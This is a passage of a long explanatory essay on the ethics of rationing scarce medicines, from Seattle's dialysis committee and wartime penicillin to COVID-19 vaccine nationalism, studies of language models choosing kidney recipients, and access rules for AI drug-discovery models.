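Seattle stopped choosing which patients to treat before Congress acted. According to the university's magazine, the committee dissolved in 1967, after patients began treating themselves at home and freed places at the centre. Sanford says the selection ended in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations covered every suitable patient doctors referred. Elsewhere in the country, many patients still went without treatment. Senator Vance Hartke estimated in 1972 that more than 8,000 Americans would die that year because they could not afford dialysis or a transplant.

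*Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement* (Rettig, 1991) traces how Medicare came to cover kidney failure. An expert committee had recommended this coverage in 1967, but the congressional staff who handled the 1972 law did not know the committee's report existed. In November 1971, a patient named Shep Glazer underwent dialysis in front of a House committee. The doctor disconnected him after about five minutes because he developed a dangerous heart rhythm. Newspapers made the event famous, but Rettig considers its influence a myth. One staff member recalled that the parent of a child with haemophilia had made a much stronger impression.

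In 1972 Jay Constantine, a Senate aide, asked why Medicare should pay for dialysis and not for long-term cancer treatment. His colleague James Mongan, a physician, answered that with kidney failure, money alone determined whether patients lived or died. On 30 September the Senate passed an amendment to cover kidney patients by 52 votes to 3, after about half an hour of debate and no hearings. It extended Medicare to patients of any age who were insured under Social Security or were the spouse or dependent child of someone who was. More than 90% of the population met that condition.

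Congress thus ended the choice among kidney patients by favouring one disease over others. Later bills to give similar coverage for HIV and heart transplants failed. The kidney coverage also left out some patients. In 2009 Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta closed a dialysis clinic that was losing $2 million to $4 million a year. The clinic's patients included 51 people without insurance, most of them undocumented immigrants.

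People often cite the programme as a warning, because its costs supposedly grew far beyond the forecasts. King (1994), in *Original vs. actual results*, disputes this. King was chief actuary of the agency that ran Medicare, so he had its reputation to defend, but he published the figures:

| Year | Official forecast | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $98 million | $99 million |
| 1977 | $242 million | $267 million |
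| 1980 | $481 million | $488 million |
| 1985 | $1,293 million | $1,094 million |
| 1990 | $2,326 million | $1,861 million |

Government actuaries made the early forecasts in less than three days, and critics at the time called them too high. Congress cut payments to clinics in the 1980s, which explains part of the later gap. The table covers only people who qualified for Medicare through kidney failure alone. King says his critics compared the forecasts with spending on all kidney patients, including those Medicare already covered because they were old or disabled.

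That larger total grew from $229 million for 16,000 patients in 1974 to $23.9 billion for 437,000 patients in 2007, according to Sanford. After inflation, spending per patient fell slightly, from about $14,300 to $13,000 in 1974 dollars. The total rose because there were 27 times as many patients. The 1967 expert committee had expected fewer than 40 suitable new patients a year per million people, but by about 2009 there were 400. Once treatment was no longer scarce, doctors stopped turning away people who were old or had other illnesses.

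Medicare's kidney programme had treated more than a million people by 2000, according to *Medicare's end stage renal disease program* (Eggers, 2000). About 554,700 Americans were on dialysis in 2022, according to *A Data Book* (2025) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Kidney patients are about 1% of the people in Medicare and account for about 7% of spending in its traditional, fee-for-service part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Coverage of End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD)* (2018). Outpatient dialysis alone cost that part of Medicare and its patients $7.6 billion in 2024 (MedPAC, 2026).

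Money could end this shortage because manufacturers could build more machines and hospitals could train more staff. A payer planning such a programme for a new medicine should expect many more patients than qualified during the shortage. If 10,000 people meet strict medical criteria while a medicine is scarce, several times as many may be able to benefit from it.

### Four conditions for a fair procedure

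In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decided which new treatments to cover. They concluded that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about which principle should win. What a society can agree on is a procedure whose results even the losers have reason to accept. They called their standard "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions:

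- Publicity: the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet patients' needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it when they learn something new.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

The Seattle committee did badly on all four. It kept its members' names and the number of its meetings secret, although the members explained their thinking to Alexander. A patient's ability to endure treatment was a relevant reason, but the committee also considered net worth and church attendance, which a poor atheist could not be expected to accept as reasons. Alexander mentions no way to appeal. For a long time the committee relied on what patients' doctors wrote, because it feared that asking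 the patients themselves for information would raise false hopes. Nobody outside the committee supervised it.

A drug company faces a similar choice when patients ask for a medicine before approval, which is called compassionate use. In 2015 Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, worked with medical ethicists at New York University to set up a panel for such requests. Doctors, ethicists and patients' representatives considered anonymized requests for a scarce cancer drug, and Janssen kept the final decision. This was better than Seattle on relevance, because the panel worked from an ethical framework and had members who knew the disease. A 2016 American law also requires companies to publish how they handle requests, including their general criteria. Appeal and enforcement are weaker, because a doctor with new medical facts must send them to the same company, and no law obliges it to supply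 the drug. The company may also have reasons it prefers not to publish, such as fear that a very sick patient's death will alarm investors.

An AI company that owns a medicine, as Insilico owns rentosertib, would face the same test as any other drug company. A company that supplies software to rank patients raises different problems. It might treat the ranking method as a trade secret, which would breach the publicity condition. If it earned a royalty on the medicine, it would profit from a ranking that favoured patients with generous insurers, and generous insurance is not a relevant reason to rank a patient higher. A hospital could hear appeals, but only if its staff could find out why the software had ranked a patient low and had the power to overrule it. Enforcement would have to cover updates too, because a new version could reorder the list without anyone deciding that it should. The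 company could meet most of these conditions by contract if hospitals insisted on them before buying.

A procedure that meets the four conditions rules out bad reasons for an allocation, but someone still has to choose among the good ones. In the invented example, one panel could give every course to group B because that saves the most lives, and another could give them all to group C because that adds the most years of life. Both panels could publish their reasons, hear appeals and meet all four conditions.

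The hospital also needs to have courses left for patients who win appeals. If it gives out all 100 on the first day, a patient who wins an appeal on the second gets nothing, so it could hold back five. But if a held-back course would have gone to group B and nobody uses it in time, half a life is lost on average. The hospital should therefore decide appeals within days and then release any courses that are left.

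### Should an AI system choose?

Transplant services already rank patients with formulas, but people set the weights. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could instead read each patient's whole file and name who should be treated. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine such models pairs of invented patients who needed the same kidney and tested how they would choose. Earlier researchers had put the same cases to members of the public.

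In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before they fell ill and how many family members depended on them. Each model chose between patients in 14 pairs, 60 times per pair. Most people favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and so did the models. Most people also favoured patients with more dependants, but the models' choices on this differed from people's and from one another's. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants.

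The second experiment showed how people and models rank one trait against another. Its eight kinds of patient were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or recovering from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes passed over a young heavy drinker recovering from cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient regardless of the other traits, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

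A third set of cases included both easy choices and ones that had divided the public. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. In the divisive cases, most models often sided with the minority. They gave more weight than people did to the expected years of life gained and hours worked after the transplant, and less to time spent waiting. Counting future working hours is close to what the Seattle committee did when it weighed a candidate's occupation and potential.

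Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of tossing a coin. People used it in nearly every kind of case, but the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people did. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Further training helped somewhat. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 58% to 77% correct when it had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also toss a coin. But the models were poor at predicting when a person would toss a coin. More than 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the person's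 coin tosses. A decision tree, a simple list of questions that anyone can follow, did about as well as Qwen, with 78% and 64%.

*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) summarised the findings for Penn State University that September. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that the models focus too narrowly on one factor, such as drinking, while people balance several. He also said the team did not mean to encourage replacing professional judgement with AI.

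These results are a good reason not to let a language model choose on its own, but they do not show that people choose better. Nothing in the studies indicates that the participants were doctors, and a majority can be wrong. Many participants would give a kidney to the lighter drinker, which looks more like a reward for good behaviour than a medical judgement. Hosseini suggests that people may toss a coin to avoid being responsible for the outcome, which is a different motive from fairness. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

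A model's failure to treat nearly equal patients as tied is the easiest fault to correct. A hospital can decide in advance how close two patients must be to count as equal, and then draw lots outside the model. A model that always puts one trait first is harder to correct, because the hospital may not notice the pattern until it has compared thousands of decisions.

### Must the system be able to explain itself?

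In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that when AI helps decide which patients get scarce treatment, its recommendations must be explainable. They grant that accurate predictions help doctors save more lives with the same supply. But some of the most accurate systems are so complex that even their designers cannot explain a particular answer. They argue that if nobody can say why a patient was denied a medicine, nobody can check the decision for bias or hold anyone responsible for it.

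The philosopher Alex John London thinks an AI system's accuracy matters more than whether its predictions can be explained, though others disagree. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, because the evidence showed that they did. He would judge an AI system the same way, by testing its predictions, and he warns that insisting on explanations may make the predictions worse.

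London's argument is convincing for treatment. A patient who recovers on lithium loses nothing if her doctor cannot explain how it works. Allocation is different because some patients are refused a medicine, and they need to know the reason to show that it is mistaken. The two positions are easier to reconcile if hospitals separate predicting outcomes from setting priorities. An opaque system could estimate each patient's risk of death, and researchers could check those estimates against actual outcomes. A published rule would then turn the estimates into an order of priority. Patients could dispute both the facts used in the estimate and the rule applied to it. When a simple model predicts nearly as well, as the decision tree did for people's choices, hospitals have little reason to accept an opaque one.

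### Are human committees any better?

Defenders of AI can reply that human committees are inconsistent and opaque too. Averaged over the 14 pairs in the first kidney experiment, about 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models', so a patient's fate would depend more on who was deciding if people made the choice. Doctors also differ in how well they write up a case, as Alexander noticed, and the Seattle members admitted to relying on intuition. One of them, a banker, told Alexander that he did not really think he had the right to choose one person over another.

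Some of this variation is honest disagreement, and a committee can reach a decision by voting without hiding it. A model that gives the same answer 60 times applies one view to everybody and leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Software has one large advantage, which is that people can test it before it decides anything. Researchers can invent 10,000 patients, change only their address or sex, and count how often the ranking changes. The Seattle committee spent an hour and a half on five candidates. At that pace, the same test would have taken 3,000 hours, and the members would have known they were being tested.

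But few researchers use this advantage. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on algorithms that allocate hospital care, organs, housing and other public goods. Many reported large gains, including waiting times cut by as much as half. Only about a third discussed the ethics of the algorithm's goal, and very few checked for bias. A hospital that buys such a system without those checks leaves the choice to an anonymous programmer instead of seven anonymous citizens.

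A committee should decide questions of value, such as whether dependants count or how to weigh the number of lives saved against the years of life gained, and should do so in public before any patient's name comes up. Software can then apply the committee's rule in the same way at every hospital. People still have to hear appeals, because software trained on earlier cases is likely to make mistakes on cases the committee did not foresee.

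## May a government put its own soldiers and citizens first?

State priority is a government's decision to put its own citizens, armed forces or essential workers ahead of other patients. In 1943 the American government supplied penicillin to its armed forces first, which left very little for American civilians. One doctor in Boston, Chester Keefer, chose which civilians could have it. In 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, several governments put their own citizens ahead of people abroad.

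### Penicillin in wartime

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, and Howard Florey's team at Oxford turned it into a drug. In February 1941 they gave it to a policeman with a severe infection. He was recovering when the supply ran out, and he died. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, the war fully occupied Britain's chemical industry, so Florey went to the United States that summer to look for manufacturers. Welch, in *Certification of Antibiotics*, estimated that in 1942 the United States still had too little penicillin to treat a hundred patients.

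In July 1943 the War Production Board, which directed American wartime industry, took control of the penicillin supply. The University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public* explains that the board assigned all of it to the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service, except for a portion for research. Civilians could get the drug only from that portion, which Keefer rationed as chairman of a National Research Council committee.

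Keefer released penicillin only for infections that it was known to treat and that other drugs had failed to cure. The patient's doctor had to send him a full medical record, and he used the results to learn what the drug could do. Many families wrote to President Roosevelt instead, often mentioning sons in the forces. This was far too slow for someone with blood poisoning. According to the University of Pennsylvania, Roosevelt's assistants forwarded the letters to Boston, which could take a month, and Keefer's office sent back a form letter asking to hear from the patient's doctor.

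Publicity sometimes worked faster. In 1943 a baby named Patricia was dying of a blood infection, and her father telephoned a New York newspaper. The editor persuaded an official at the War Production Board to release some penicillin, and a car with a police escort delivered it within hours. Patricia was much better the next morning. Time's *Rush on Penicillin* describes the many requests that followed, nearly all of which failed.

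Marie Barker, a 19-year-old in Chicago who was engaged to a soldier, wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt asking for penicillin. Doctors refused her because the infection had reached her heart, and she died. Their refusal was consistent with the evidence at the time. The National Research Council had tried penicillin on 17 patients with bacterial endocarditis, a heart infection that killed 97% of patients. Four died, ten did not noticeably improve, and two of the other three soon relapsed.

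The evidence was misleading, probably because the doses were too small. Doctors usually gave about 40,000 units a day. In August 1943 Leo Loewe, a doctor in Brooklyn, gave a dying man 200,000 units a day together with a drug that slows clotting, and the man recovered. Loewe could do this because the manufacturer Pfizer supplied him directly. Of the 54 patients in his second report, 16 died. In December 1944 the Council accepted endocarditis as a reason for treatment, according to de Kruif's *Conquest of a Killer* (1945).

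Even if Keefer had known this in 1943, he would have had a reason to refuse endocarditis patients. By 1945 most of them were getting at least a million units a day for five weeks, or 35 million units, while a severe blood infection took about 1 million. Treating one endocarditis patient therefore took the same amount as treating 35 patients with severe blood infections, equal to nearly 9% of what American factories made in May 1943. But a committee that refuses a patient because others would benefit more should tell her so, and should keep testing the treatment. If Pfizer had not supplied Loewe outside the rationing system, the Council might have taken much longer to find its mistake.

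### How the shortage ended

The War Production Board picked 21 companies from more than 175 and gave them priority for building materials. According to Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021), the Board also gave the companies government scientists' findings and asked them to share their manufacturing methods with one another. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, had found that a by-product of corn milling raised the yield tenfold, and that a mould from a local cantaloupe grew well in deep tanks instead of small flasks.

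The table combines the American Chemical Society's output figures with prices from the society, de Kruif and Time's *Penicillin Production*. One treatment here means a million units.

| Year | US output (billion units) | Treatments that output allowed | Price per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 | $200 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million | $35 (June) |
| 1945 | 6,800 | 6.8 million | $8.50 (early in the year) |
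| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million | under $1 |

The Board allowed limited sales of penicillin through hospitals in May 1944. At first few could buy it. Around one shipyard hospital on the West Coast, only the three hospitals with the most patients received any, according to Kaiser Permanente (2014). Time reported that demand still exceeded supply in June, because doctors were finding new uses faster than factories could expand. Pharmacies could sell penicillin from 15 March 1945. In Britain, where the drug came from, the health minister told Parliament in August 1944 that all official supplies except those for trials had gone to the forces and to air-raid casualties (Hansard, 1944). The British public could not buy penicillin until June 1946.

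Military priority thus kept penicillin from nearly all American civilians for about ten months. HistoryNet puts the army's share of output at 85% by 1944, but even a tenth of that year's output was eight times the country's total for 1943. Civilians probably got penicillin sooner than they would have without the war, because military orders gave companies a reason to build the plants.

Soldiers also had a medical claim to penicillin, since it works very well on infected wounds. But Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who served in North Africa, later recalled that the army there gave scarce penicillin to men with gonorrhoea before men with infected wounds, because the men with gonorrhoea could return to the front within days. Treating gonorrhoea took only 150,000 units, so the amount needed for one severe infection could return six men to duty. Judged by medical need, this policy was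 indefensible, and a government can justify it only if winning the war sooner would save more lives than the drug would have saved in the hospital.

### Who got the first COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments started buying vaccines before anyone knew which would work. So and Woo (2020), writing in the BMJ, counted orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Rich countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of those doses. Japan, Australia and Canada together had ordered more than a billion doses but had less than 1% of the world's recorded cases.

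Some of this early ordering was sensible insurance, because a country that ordered from six companies might have ended up with one working vaccine, and early orders helped companies build factories before the trials ended. But most of the leading vaccines worked, so buyers held contracts for far more doses than they could use, while countries that had ordered later waited behind them.

The United States went further by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Makers of filters, bags and other materials had to serve companies with American vaccine contracts first. The government did not need a formal export ban, since the contracts took up almost everything the factories made. By March 2021 it had given money but no doses to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, according to an opinion article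 in the Los Angeles Times (2021). In Mexico, 1% of people had received a shot. The United States had just agreed to send 4 million AstraZeneca doses to Mexico and Canada, but nobody in the United States could have used those doses because American regulators had not authorised them.

The European Union also gave itself power to stop exports and blocked a shipment to Australia, but it let most of them through.

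India's decision hurt COVAX most. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, was supposed to provide most of COVAX's early doses. In late March 2021, as infections rose steeply, India stopped nearly all exports. By May it was recording up to 400,000 cases a day. UNICEF, which shipped the vaccines, said that month that COVAX had delivered 65 million doses when it should have delivered at least 170 million. India did not resume supplies to COVAX until November, long after its wave of infections had passed.

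COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for a fifth of the people in every participating country. It reached 1 billion only in mid-January 2022. By then fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had depended so heavily on one factory complex in one country that it had no adequate substitute when that country's government changed its mind.

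### How many deaths could wider sharing have prevented?

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries and territories from December 2020 to December 2021. They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and then ran it again without vaccines. They also estimated that about 157,000 more people would have lived if every country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its population, and about 599,000 more if every country had met the World Health Organization's (WHO) target of 40%.

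These two figures describe the value of extra doses, because the model adds vaccines in poor countries without taking any from rich ones. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore and colleagues, 2022) addresses sharing more directly. It uses data from 152 countries and models what would have happened if the doses that existed in 2021 had been distributed according to need instead of wealth. Full sharing would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths. If rich countries had also kept restrictions such as distancing for longer, to make up for the protection they gave away, the number would have risen to 3.8 million.

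Much of the larger figure therefore depends on rich countries accepting fewer vaccines and more restrictions, which voters would probably have resisted. Both studies also rest on uncertain death counts, since many poor countries do not register most deaths. Watson and colleagues left out China because its size and unusual epidemic would have dominated the result. They also assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, whereas many would have stayed at home as deaths rose.

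Redistributing doses is harder in practice than in a model. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Some of the people counted as saved in the model would have died anyway because their countries lacked refrigerators and staff. But rich countries caused part of the problem by keeping doses until they had nearly expired. The evidence supports the conclusion that unequal distribution caused several hundred thousand deaths or more, but not a precise number.

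### Four views of what a government owes foreigners

Defenders of strong national priority hold that a government acts for its citizens as a lawyer acts for a client, since citizens pay its taxes and must obey its laws. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that full duties of social justice hold only among people under the same government. But he also thought that everyone has a humanitarian duty to people in extreme need. His view could allow a government to vaccinate its elderly before foreigners. It would be much harder to use his view to defend booster shots for healthy adults, which the American government announced in August 2021, when under 2% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

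Other philosophers let a government put its own people first only up to a point. Ferguson and Caplan, in *Love thy neighbour?* (2021), say that officials' jobs give them special duties, so some partiality is part of justice. Emanuel and colleagues, in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), propose that a government may keep doses only while it needs them, alongside reasonable public health measures, to hold deaths below crisis level. They compare that level to a bad influenza season, a risk that countries normally accept without closing schools. By this standard, India was entitled to stop exports in April 2021, but probably not to keep withholding doses into the autumn.

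The limit is a matter of judgement, so a government that wants to keep its doses can always find a reason to call the situation a crisis. Societies also tolerate influenza deaths partly out of habit, which is a weak basis for deciding how many deaths abroad a country may ignore.

The Fair Priority Model, which Emanuel and colleagues published in *Science* in 2020, starts from the world as a whole. It has three phases:

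1. Doses go where each one prevents the most years of life lost to early death.
2. The ranking also counts how much each dose would reduce poverty and economic loss.
3. Doses go first to countries where the virus is spreading fastest, to end transmission.

The first phase measures every death against the same standard life expectancy. The death of a 30-year-old in Chad therefore counts as the same number of lost years as the death of a 30-year-old in Japan, although people in Chad on average die much younger. The model does not always favour poor countries. COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, so a dose could prevent more deaths in an ageing country than in a young one. The model also needs good forecasts of deaths, which officials seldom have early in a pandemic.

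WHO instead planned to divide the first doses by population, giving each country enough for 3% of its people and then up to 20%. Emanuel and colleagues objected that this ignores how much countries' situations differ. A country with almost no infections would get as many doses per person as one whose hospitals were full. The plan's advantage is that it requires only population figures, which governments can agree on before they know who will be hit hardest.

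Suppose country X makes 100 courses of a medicine. X has 10 million people and 120 patients. Because X has good hospitals, the medicine cuts these patients' risk of death only from 20% to 5%. Country Y has 30 million people and 300 patients, whose risk falls from 50% to 10%. Each life saved adds the same number of years. Without the medicine, 24 patients in X would die, and X's government regards 18 deaths as normal.

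| Rule | Courses for X | Courses for Y | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong national priority | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Priority for X until deaths fall to 18 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| By population | 25 | 75 | 34 |
| Fair Priority Model, first phase | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Limiting national priority saves 15 of the 25 lives that strong priority loses, and X's government can still tell its voters that it dealt with the crisis at home first. The Fair Priority Model also saves more lives than strong priority, under which X keeps everything, unless Y loses more than 62 of its 100 courses to spoilage or delay.

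Limited priority seems the best of the four for governments that answer to voters, if someone sets the limit before the shortage begins. But it works badly for a disease that is not an epidemic. Pulmonary fibrosis kills roughly the same number of people every year, so deaths never rise above the normal level and the rule would give the producing country no priority. A government would need another measure, such as the number of its patients likely to die before the next delivery.

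### Does paying for a medicine earn a first claim?

Governments that kept early vaccines often said they had earned them. The United States committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines before any were approved, and its taxpayers would have lost much of the money if the vaccines had failed. A stronger argument is that if a government must share the first doses equally with countries that paid nothing, it has less reason to pay for factories, and everyone may wait longer.

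The argument has force when the money creates supply that would not otherwise exist. Suppose a factory can make 100 courses a month and a government pays for a second line that makes 50 more. If the government keeps those 50, foreigners still have the original 100 and are no worse off. If it uses the same money to buy 50 of the existing 100, it has only moved its citizens up the queue. American spending on penicillin mostly added supply. Advance orders for COVID-19 vaccines did some of both, and the American priority ratings on scarce materials mostly moved Americans up the queue, since they could slow production elsewhere.

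Even a government that increases a medicine's supply is rarely the only contributor. Oxford scientists brought penicillin to Peoria, Illinois, so Britain would have had first claim if discovery earned one. In practice the allies shared the drug. Howard Florey, one of the Oxford scientists, credited American manufacturers with providing enough for all severe British and American casualties in Normandy. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, which let companies start designing vaccines at once. Volunteers in Brazil, Argentina and South Africa took part in the vaccine trials. Pfizer has said that its vaccine requires 280 materials from 19 countries.

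Governments have also been inconsistent in applying the argument that a country hosting production has first claim to the medicine. By that argument, South Africa had first claim to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine that the South African company Aspen bottled in 2021, but millions of those doses went to Europe while fewer than a tenth of South Africans were fully vaccinated. South Africa had signed a contract that barred it from restricting exports. In practice, a country's bargaining power mattered more than whether it hosted the factory.

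A fair version of the claim would cover only what the country contributed, and would end once its most urgent patients were treated. The contributors to an AI-discovered medicine may be even more scattered. One country may have the company that built the software, another the factory, and a third the patients who took the risk of joining the trials. The patients in rentosertib's Chinese trials, and others like them, have a better claim to early treatment than the citizens of a country that only hosts the computers.

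### What the Pandemic Agreement would set aside

The failures of 2021 led WHO's members to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. They adopted it on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding treaty, according to WHO, but it is not yet in force. Under its main provision on sharing, manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO would give it rapid access in a pandemic emergency to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they are made. They would donate at least 10% of their output, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at an affordable price. WHO would distribute these supplies by public health risk and need.

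Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that is 2.2 billion, more than COVAX's target for the year and over twice what it delivered. The timing matters as much as the amount, because WHO would receive its share each week instead of waiting for rich countries to receive theirs. The other 80% would still go to whoever had ordered it. A contract binds only the company that signs it, so a host government could still block exports, as India did.

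The details belong in an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and countries cannot start ratifying the treaty until they agree on the annex. Under it, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would share the resulting products. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the new deadline is the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

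Each side fears handing over its part first. African countries say that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must be treated as equally important. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that they have proposed a model in which countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and a manufacturer gets access only after signing a contract to share benefits. One reply is that companies can often find a sequence elsewhere, so a country gains little by withholding it. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return.

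The negotiators also disagree about when benefits begin. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause a serious international outbreak but not a pandemic, and are unwilling to promise vaccines or medicines in return at that stage. (Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.) A country with an outbreak would be reasonably reluctant to accept this, because it would have to give up its samples when it most needed treatment and would have a claim to medicines only if the disease spread around the world.

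Rich countries also have reason to fear that other governments might not report dangerous pathogens promptly. Many of them want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen, and the European Union worries that some would avoid reporting by saying that there was no active risk. Other governments reply that they should assess the risk first, because scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that does not yet threaten anyone. Governments also disagree about whether sharing should be a legal duty.

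Negotiators made some progress in September 2026, when they moved towards identifying pathogens through a regularly updated list and a test for new ones. Most rich countries want the definition to "include" these two groups, which would leave room for others. Many developing countries want it to be "comprised of" them, so that everyone knows what the duties cover.

Delay has its own drawbacks. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who helped lead the original talks and returned in November to help lead these, warned that when negotiations run long, the people who understand them leave (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Turnover is especially hard on African countries, which may send one or two negotiators where others send 20 or more. The United States, which had the most power over vaccine supplies in 2021, has left WHO and so would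 not be bound by the result.

### Medicines for diseases that do not spread

None of this would help a patient with cancer or pulmonary fibrosis. The draft annex defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one capable of sustained transmission between people, and the manufacturers' duty covers only products against the pathogen causing a pandemic emergency. An AI-discovered antiviral could qualify if its maker had signed a contract, but the pulmonary fibrosis drug rentosertib could not, even if every patient with the disease needed it and one country held the whole supply.

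Governments also have less self-interest in sharing a medicine for a disease that isn't contagious. During the COVID-19 pandemic, advocates of sharing told rich countries that uncontrolled spread abroad could produce new variants and disrupt trade. Untreated lung fibrosis in Peru does not endanger anyone in France, so the case for sharing has to rest on what people owe patients in other countries.

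The company that owns the medicine could still copy the agreement's main idea by reserving a fifth of each month's output for patients outside the countries that buy early, and writing this into its first supply contracts. If the first factory could treat 50,000 people a year, 10,000 of those places would go to patients whose governments had not ordered in time. The company would have to do this before any government had bought the full output. Preferably, it would also have factories in more than one country, so that a single export ban could not stop every delivery.

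## Who gets to use the AI systems that find the medicines?

If nobody has worked on a disease, its patients have no medicine to queue for. Which diseases researchers work on depends partly on who can use the most capable AI models and the computing power that runs them. Companies and governments decide who gets this access years before anyone rations a drug.

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the blog post *Abundant Intelligence* that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI find a cure for cancer, or tutor every student on earth. He wrote that if computing power were limited, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He hoped to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week.

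More capacity does not remove the choice, because people find new uses for it. A week after the post, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video-making model, and an app to go with it. Within days, Altman wrote that users were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for very small audiences. People wanted the videos and OpenAI planned to find a way to make money from them, without anyone deciding that they mattered more than cancer research.

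Researchers may lack the computing power or the permission to use a model. Computing power is physically scarce, since a chip that is running one job cannot run another at the same time. But a company with enough chips can let another laboratory use its model without taking it away from anyone, so it needs a reason other than scarcity to refuse.

### How much computing power does discovery need?

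Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step towards some medicines. Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, or about 2,500 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says the vast majority of protein designers could not afford this. Claude then made more than 30 free biology models run about four times as fast on average, and Anthropic published the code. At that speed, the same work would cost about $2,500 if all the computing went to running such models.

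Even the original amount of computing is tiny compared with the ten gigawatts Altman had in mind. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and its cooling, so one megawatt, a ten-thousandth of that capacity, runs about 700 of them. In a year they could work on about 2,500 targets.

Society does not have to choose between patients and students when using AI to design proteins. However, a designed protein is a long way from a medicine, and a cure for cancer might need far more resources. If a small laboratory goes without these AI systems, the more likely reason is that it cannot pay $10,000 or is not allowed to use the best models.

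### GPT-Rosalind's access rules

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation can get access only if it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse, and limits the model to approved users on secure systems. At first only business customers in the United States could qualify. OpenAI said it was working with organisations including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher and the non-profit Allen Institute.

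During this trial period, OpenAI's *Request access* also required applicants to show that they had procedures for reporting misconduct, protection against misuse by their own staff and a named person responsible for safety. The person applying had to pass a government ID check. On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current arrangements:

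| Route | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery tier | Organisations with a business agreement | An older model with stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments |
| Research tier | The same organisations, after a further review | Models for frontier biology, including the newest one for a limited number of them |
| Academic plan | Laboratories at US universities | Free places, but no way to build the model into their own software |

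A laboratory that OpenAI refuses access to GPT-Rosalind loses an advantage but can still use the company's general models. In OpenAI's own tests at launch, GPT-Rosalind beat its general model on 6 of 11 kinds of research task, though the newest Rosalind model may have a bigger lead. Anyone can connect the general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools free of charge.

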